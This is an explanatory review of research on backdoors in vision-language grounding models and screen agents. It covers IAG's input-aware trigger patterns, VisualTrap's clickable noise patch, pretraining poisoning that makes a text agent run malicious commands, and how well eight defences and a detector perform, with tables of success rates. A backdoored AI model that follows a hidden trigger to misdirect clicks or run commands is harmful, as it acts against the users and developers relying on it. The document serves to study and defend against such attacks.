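Many earlier backdoors in multimodal models produced a fixed output. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes TrojVLM, which makes a model insert predefined text into its answer. A fixed bounding box would be much less useful to an attacker, because every image has different objects in different places.

The trigger in *IAG* is "input-aware", meaning it depends on the image and on the object the attacker wants chosen. A small separate network takes the image and a description of that object, such as "woman in pink", and produces a faint pattern to add to the whole image. This network and the grounding model are trained together, so one backdoor can make the model select any object the attacker can describe.

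The pattern works much like a second referring expression that people can't interpret and that overrides the user's. If the user asks for the man but the pattern is tied to the woman in pink, the model selects the woman. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know what the user will ask.

A comparison with Imperio, an earlier backdoor for image classifiers, supports this reading. The researchers adapted Imperio so that its pattern depended on the attacker's description but not on the photograph. On RefCOCO, it sent InternVL-2.5-8B to the attacker's region 65.5% of the time, almost as often as the input-aware pattern (66.9%). Imperio's pattern can't contain the object's position, so the model must have extracted the description from the pattern and used it to locate the object in the photograph. Adapting the pattern to the image matters more on web pages, where it raises the success rate from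 16.0% to 32.3%.

The input-aware pattern may also contain information about position. When InternVL received the pattern without the photograph, it still returned the attacker's region for 63.0% of the RefCOCO items. A description alone wouldn't let the model place a box on an image it hasn't received.

### Success rates and accuracy on clean images

The researchers tested three models on the RefCOCO family, on Flickr30k Entities (photographs with a box for each phrase in their captions) and on web pages from ShowUI, a dataset for screen agents. They altered 5% of the training data. The table shows how often the backdoored model returned the attacker's region when the trigger was present, followed by accuracy on clean images without and with the backdoor. A predicted box counts as a match if its IoU is above 0.5, except on ShowUI, where its centre must fall inside the element.

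| Validation set | LLaVA-1.5-7B, attack | LLaVA, clean images | InternVL-2.5-8B, attack | InternVL, clean images | Ferret-7B, attack | Ferret, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 58.9% | 82.1 → 80.7% | 66.9% | 90.3 → 89.5% | 48.9% | 87.5 → 85.3% |
| RefCOCO+ | 54.7% | 69.6 → 71.4% | 68.1% | 85.2 → 84.1% | 40.7% | 80.8 → 78.5% |
| RefCOCOg | 47.3% | 78.0 → 77.6% | 50.2% | 86.7 → 84.6% | 35.3% | 83.9 → 81.7% |
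| Flickr30k Entities | 40.0% | 75.4 → 73.2% | 45.8% | 81.9 → 80.3% | 53.8% | 80.4 → 77.5% |
| ShowUI (web) | 25.7% | 63.7 → 61.0% | 32.3% | 76.7 → 75.7% | 34.7% | 79.0 → 77.7% |

These rates are far above chance. When a clean model boxed a random object, the box matched the attacker's region at most 9.3% of the time.

A backdoored model can't be expected to find the attacker's object more often than it would if a user asked for it openly, so its clean accuracy is a ceiling on the attack's success. InternVL reaches about 75% of that ceiling on RefCOCO, 59% on RefCOCOg and 43% on ShowUI. The attack is weakest on web pages, where a wrong answer can do the most harm. A page can contain hundreds of possible targets, which gives the model more wrong ones to choose from when it follows a hidden description.

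The paper reports that clean accuracy drops by less than 3%. This is true for the validation sets in the table, but Ferret's accuracy drops more on some sets in the full results, for example from 73.1% to 68.9% on one of the RefCOCO+ test splits.

Altering only 1% of the data lowered the success rate by about 5 points. The attacker also doesn't need training images from the dataset the model will be tested on. InternVL with a backdoor planted using RefCOCO returned the attacker's region for 63.2% of items on RefCOCO+ and 53.7% on RefCOCOg.

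### How visible the trigger is

The researchers measured visibility by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which for images is

20 × log₁₀(255 / e)

where e is the typical (root-mean-square) change in a colour value. Their triggered images score between 31.5 and 32.1 decibels, so e is between 6 and 7 on the 0–255 scale. They call the trigger unnoticeable because earlier work treats scores above about 30 as hard to see, but they didn't ask anyone to look for it. A change of that size is easy to hide in grass or a patterned shirt, and it might show on a plain white page.

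They also argue that changing the image alone isn't enough. An ordinary white-box attack with a budget of 8/255 made InternVL select the attacker's region for only 5.4% of RefCOCO items and 5.0% of ShowUI items. However, this version of the attack was weak because it took 50 steps of one fiftieth of the budget each, so a pixel could reach the limit only if every step went in the same direction. With twice the budget, Ran and Zhao moved 45% to 63% of clicks on unaltered models to a chosen element.

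The stronger reason to plant a backdoor is convenience. The attacker can generate the trigger pattern with a single pass through a small network, whereas a white-box attack needs many rounds of calculation for each image.

### Eight defences

The researchers tried eight defences, all on InternVL. The table gives the results for RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg.

| Defence | What it does | Attack, RefCOCO+ | Clean images, RefCOCO+ | Attack, RefCOCOg | Clean images, RefCOCOg |
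|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.1% | 84.1% | 50.2% | 84.6% |
| Spectral Signature | Looks for altered examples in the training data | 67.5% | 83.2% | 50.8% | 84.8% |
| Beatrix | Looks for unusual internal features | 67.2% | 82.9% | 54.2% | 83.2% |
| Mean filter | Averages neighbouring pixels | 68.2% | 83.5% | 49.1% | 82.1% |
| Median filter | Takes the middle value of neighbouring pixels | 68.5% | 84.5% | 48.5% | 82.7% |
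| JPEG compression | Discards fine detail | 61.6% | 72.8% | 41.4% | 82.0% |
| Retraining | Continues training on clean data | 63.9% | 84.2% | 47.2% | 84.1% |
| 8-bit weights | Stores the weights less precisely | 67.5% | 83.6% | 50.1% | 83.6% |
| PAR | Fine-tunes the model to remove backdoors | 67.8% | 83.2% | 50.9% | 82.6% |

Only compression and retraining had a consistent effect, and neither came close to removing the backdoor. Spectral Signature also needs the training data, so it wouldn't help someone who downloads a finished model.

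Compression at the same quality setting removed more than 90% of the targeted clicks in *MissClick*, where the attack relied on pixel patterns that happened to mislead an existing model. A model with a planted trigger has learned to respond to the pattern, so even a copy damaged by compression can apparently still produce the response.

Compression lowered clean accuracy by 14.5 points on RefCOCO but by only 2.6 on RefCOCOg, even though both use photographs from COCO. Something specific to the RefCOCO test may have caused the larger loss, so it is weak evidence that compression reduces accuracy too much to be practical.

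Some newer defences haven't been tested on grounding backdoors. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that a method requiring no retraining reduces attack success to near zero, but its tests cover question answering and captioning.

### VisualTrap and screen agents

*VisualTrap* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) plants a simpler backdoor in models for screen agents. The trigger is a patch of noise, 20 by 20 pixels by default, and the model learns to click on it wherever it appears. The researchers altered 10% of the examples that teach the model to locate screen elements, then tested the model on ScreenSpot, the earlier version of ScreenSpot-v2.

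| Model | Clean accuracy, without → with backdoor | Clicks on the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 71.0 → 71.6% | 94.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 79.0 → 78.7% | 94.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 83.5 → 82.0% | 95.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 41.6 → 41.4% | 60.1% |

When the researchers altered 5% of the training examples and trained only the vision part of the model, the attack still succeeded close to 90% of the time. The Qwen2-VL models also clicked on the patch in at least 96% of desktop screenshots, although their screen training covered only web pages and phones.

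*VisualTrap* trains a fixed rule, "click on the patch", but the attacker can aim the click by placing the patch on any element. In one example, a patch on the "Accept All" button makes an agent agree to cookies when it was supposed to search for a laptop. *IAG* classes *VisualTrap* with fixed-target attacks, which understates this flexibility. The rule is also much easier to learn than *IAG*'s "find whatever this pattern describes", which probably explains most of the difference between about 95% for *VisualTrap* and 26% to 35% for *IAG* on web pages.

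The backdoor often survives further training by an honest developer. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen2-VL models on clean data for phone and web tasks, using LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights. The resulting agents still acted on the patch in 73% to 91% of phone tests and 91% to 98% of web tests. On clean screens, they completed about as many steps as agents without the backdoor.

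A sound plan doesn't protect the agent either. When GPT-4o planned each action and the backdoored model only located the element, the agent clicked the patch in 82% to 88% of web tests and about 40% of desktop tests. Ye and colleagues suggest the desktop rate is lower because shrinking the larger screenshots distorts the patch.

The only defence the researchers tested was more training on clean grounding examples. If the backdoor was in the language part of the model, a clean set 30% as large as the original training data cut the attack's success rate from 80% to 40%. If it was in the vision part, even a set 50% as large had little effect. The researchers acknowledge that retraining all the weights for a new task might erase the backdoor, but they didn't test this.

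### What each attacker has to control

The attacker in *IAG* trains the model and persuades people to install it. The attacker in *VisualTrap* needs only to get altered examples into a dataset that someone else uses, and never touches the weights. (Ye and colleagues also consider a developer who downloads a model with the backdoor already in it.)

Once the model is in use, *IAG* becomes the harder attack to carry out. Its pattern covers the whole image, so an attacker targeting a screen must control all of it, as in *MissClick*. *VisualTrap* needs only a small patch, which would fit in a product picture or a profile photo.

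### Whether people install weights from strangers

Both attacks depend on someone adopting a model without knowing how it was trained. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) write in *IDEA* that organisations often deploy screen-agent models from public sites faster than anyone can check their origin, but they give no measurements. None of these papers documents a backdoored grounding model in real use.

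The first half of the assumption is easy to believe, because much of this field uses models that one group has built from another's weights, including OS-Atlas, UGround and SenseNova-SI. Anyone who wants a good screen agent often has to use a derivative because the original developer didn't train a model for that purpose. An attacker would still have to make a model that people prefer to the alternatives, and then get images containing the trigger into its input.

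Checking a file's digital signature or fingerprint against the publisher's would stop an attacker from passing off an altered copy as the official release. It can't show that the publisher is honest, so it wouldn't help with a new derivative from an unknown group. It also wouldn't help against altered training data, because even an honest developer's genuine release would contain the backdoor.

That second route may need very little data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) altered 0.1% of a text model's pretraining data to plant a backdoor that survived all later stages of training. The finished 4-billion-parameter agent ran a malicious command about 92% of the time when the trigger was an ordinary file path in the user's request, but 10% of the time when it was a rare string inserted into an unrelated task. These agents work with text, so the figures may not apply to visual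 grounding.

To repair a backdoored model, *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (2026) identifies suspicious parts and restores their original pretrained values. This requires a clean pretrained model, which exists if the attacker fine-tuned a public model but not if the original training data were already altered.

### Why accuracy tests miss the trigger

Ordinary tests don't contain the trigger, so two models that give the same answers on clean images get the same score, even if they respond differently to the trigger. Adding more clean images to the test doesn't reveal this difference.

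A small loss of accuracy isn't a useful sign of a backdoor. On the ShowUI test, the backdoor lowered accuracy by 1 to 3 points, but with only 300 images, each score has a margin of error of about 5 points. The clearest side effect in *IAG* is InternVL's drop from 82.7% to 78.4% on MMBench, a benchmark of general questions. Harmless fine-tuning can have the same effect, as it did when Qwen3-VL-8B was trained to reject false descriptions.

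Kou and colleagues test whether the instruction still controls where an agent clicks. Before the agent acts, their detector checks whether its internal state is unusual. If so, the detector replaces the instruction with requests for other visible elements and measures how much the state changes. It also blurs parts of the screen in turn. On a clean screen, changing the instruction should have a large effect, and blurring an unrelated region should have little. A trigger disrupts at least one of these patterns.

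Researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL-3B a backdoor like the one in *VisualTrap*. Their detector caught 96.2% of the hijacked clicks, raised false alarms on less than 1% of clean steps, and made clean steps take about a tenth longer. A simpler test for unusual internal states alone caught 53.2%. On OS-Atlas, which the researchers had held back until the method was final, the detector caught 88.3% of clicks hijacked by the same kind of backdoor.

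At a false-alarm rate of 0.7% per step, an agent would stop for at least one false alarm in about 13% of 20-step tasks, if the alarms were independent. Halving the permitted false-alarm rate reduced detection of the *VisualTrap*-like backdoor in Qwen to 70.2%.

They didn't test *IAG*. Its pattern has no single region to blur, but asking for several objects in the same image might expose it, because the boxes would keep landing in one place. An attacker could train the model to avoid this. Kou and colleagues built one such backdoor, with a faint icon tiled over the whole screen, and still caught 89.8% of its hijacked clicks. The icon's 15% opacity can change a colour value by up to 38, so *IAG*'s fainter pattern could be harder to detect.
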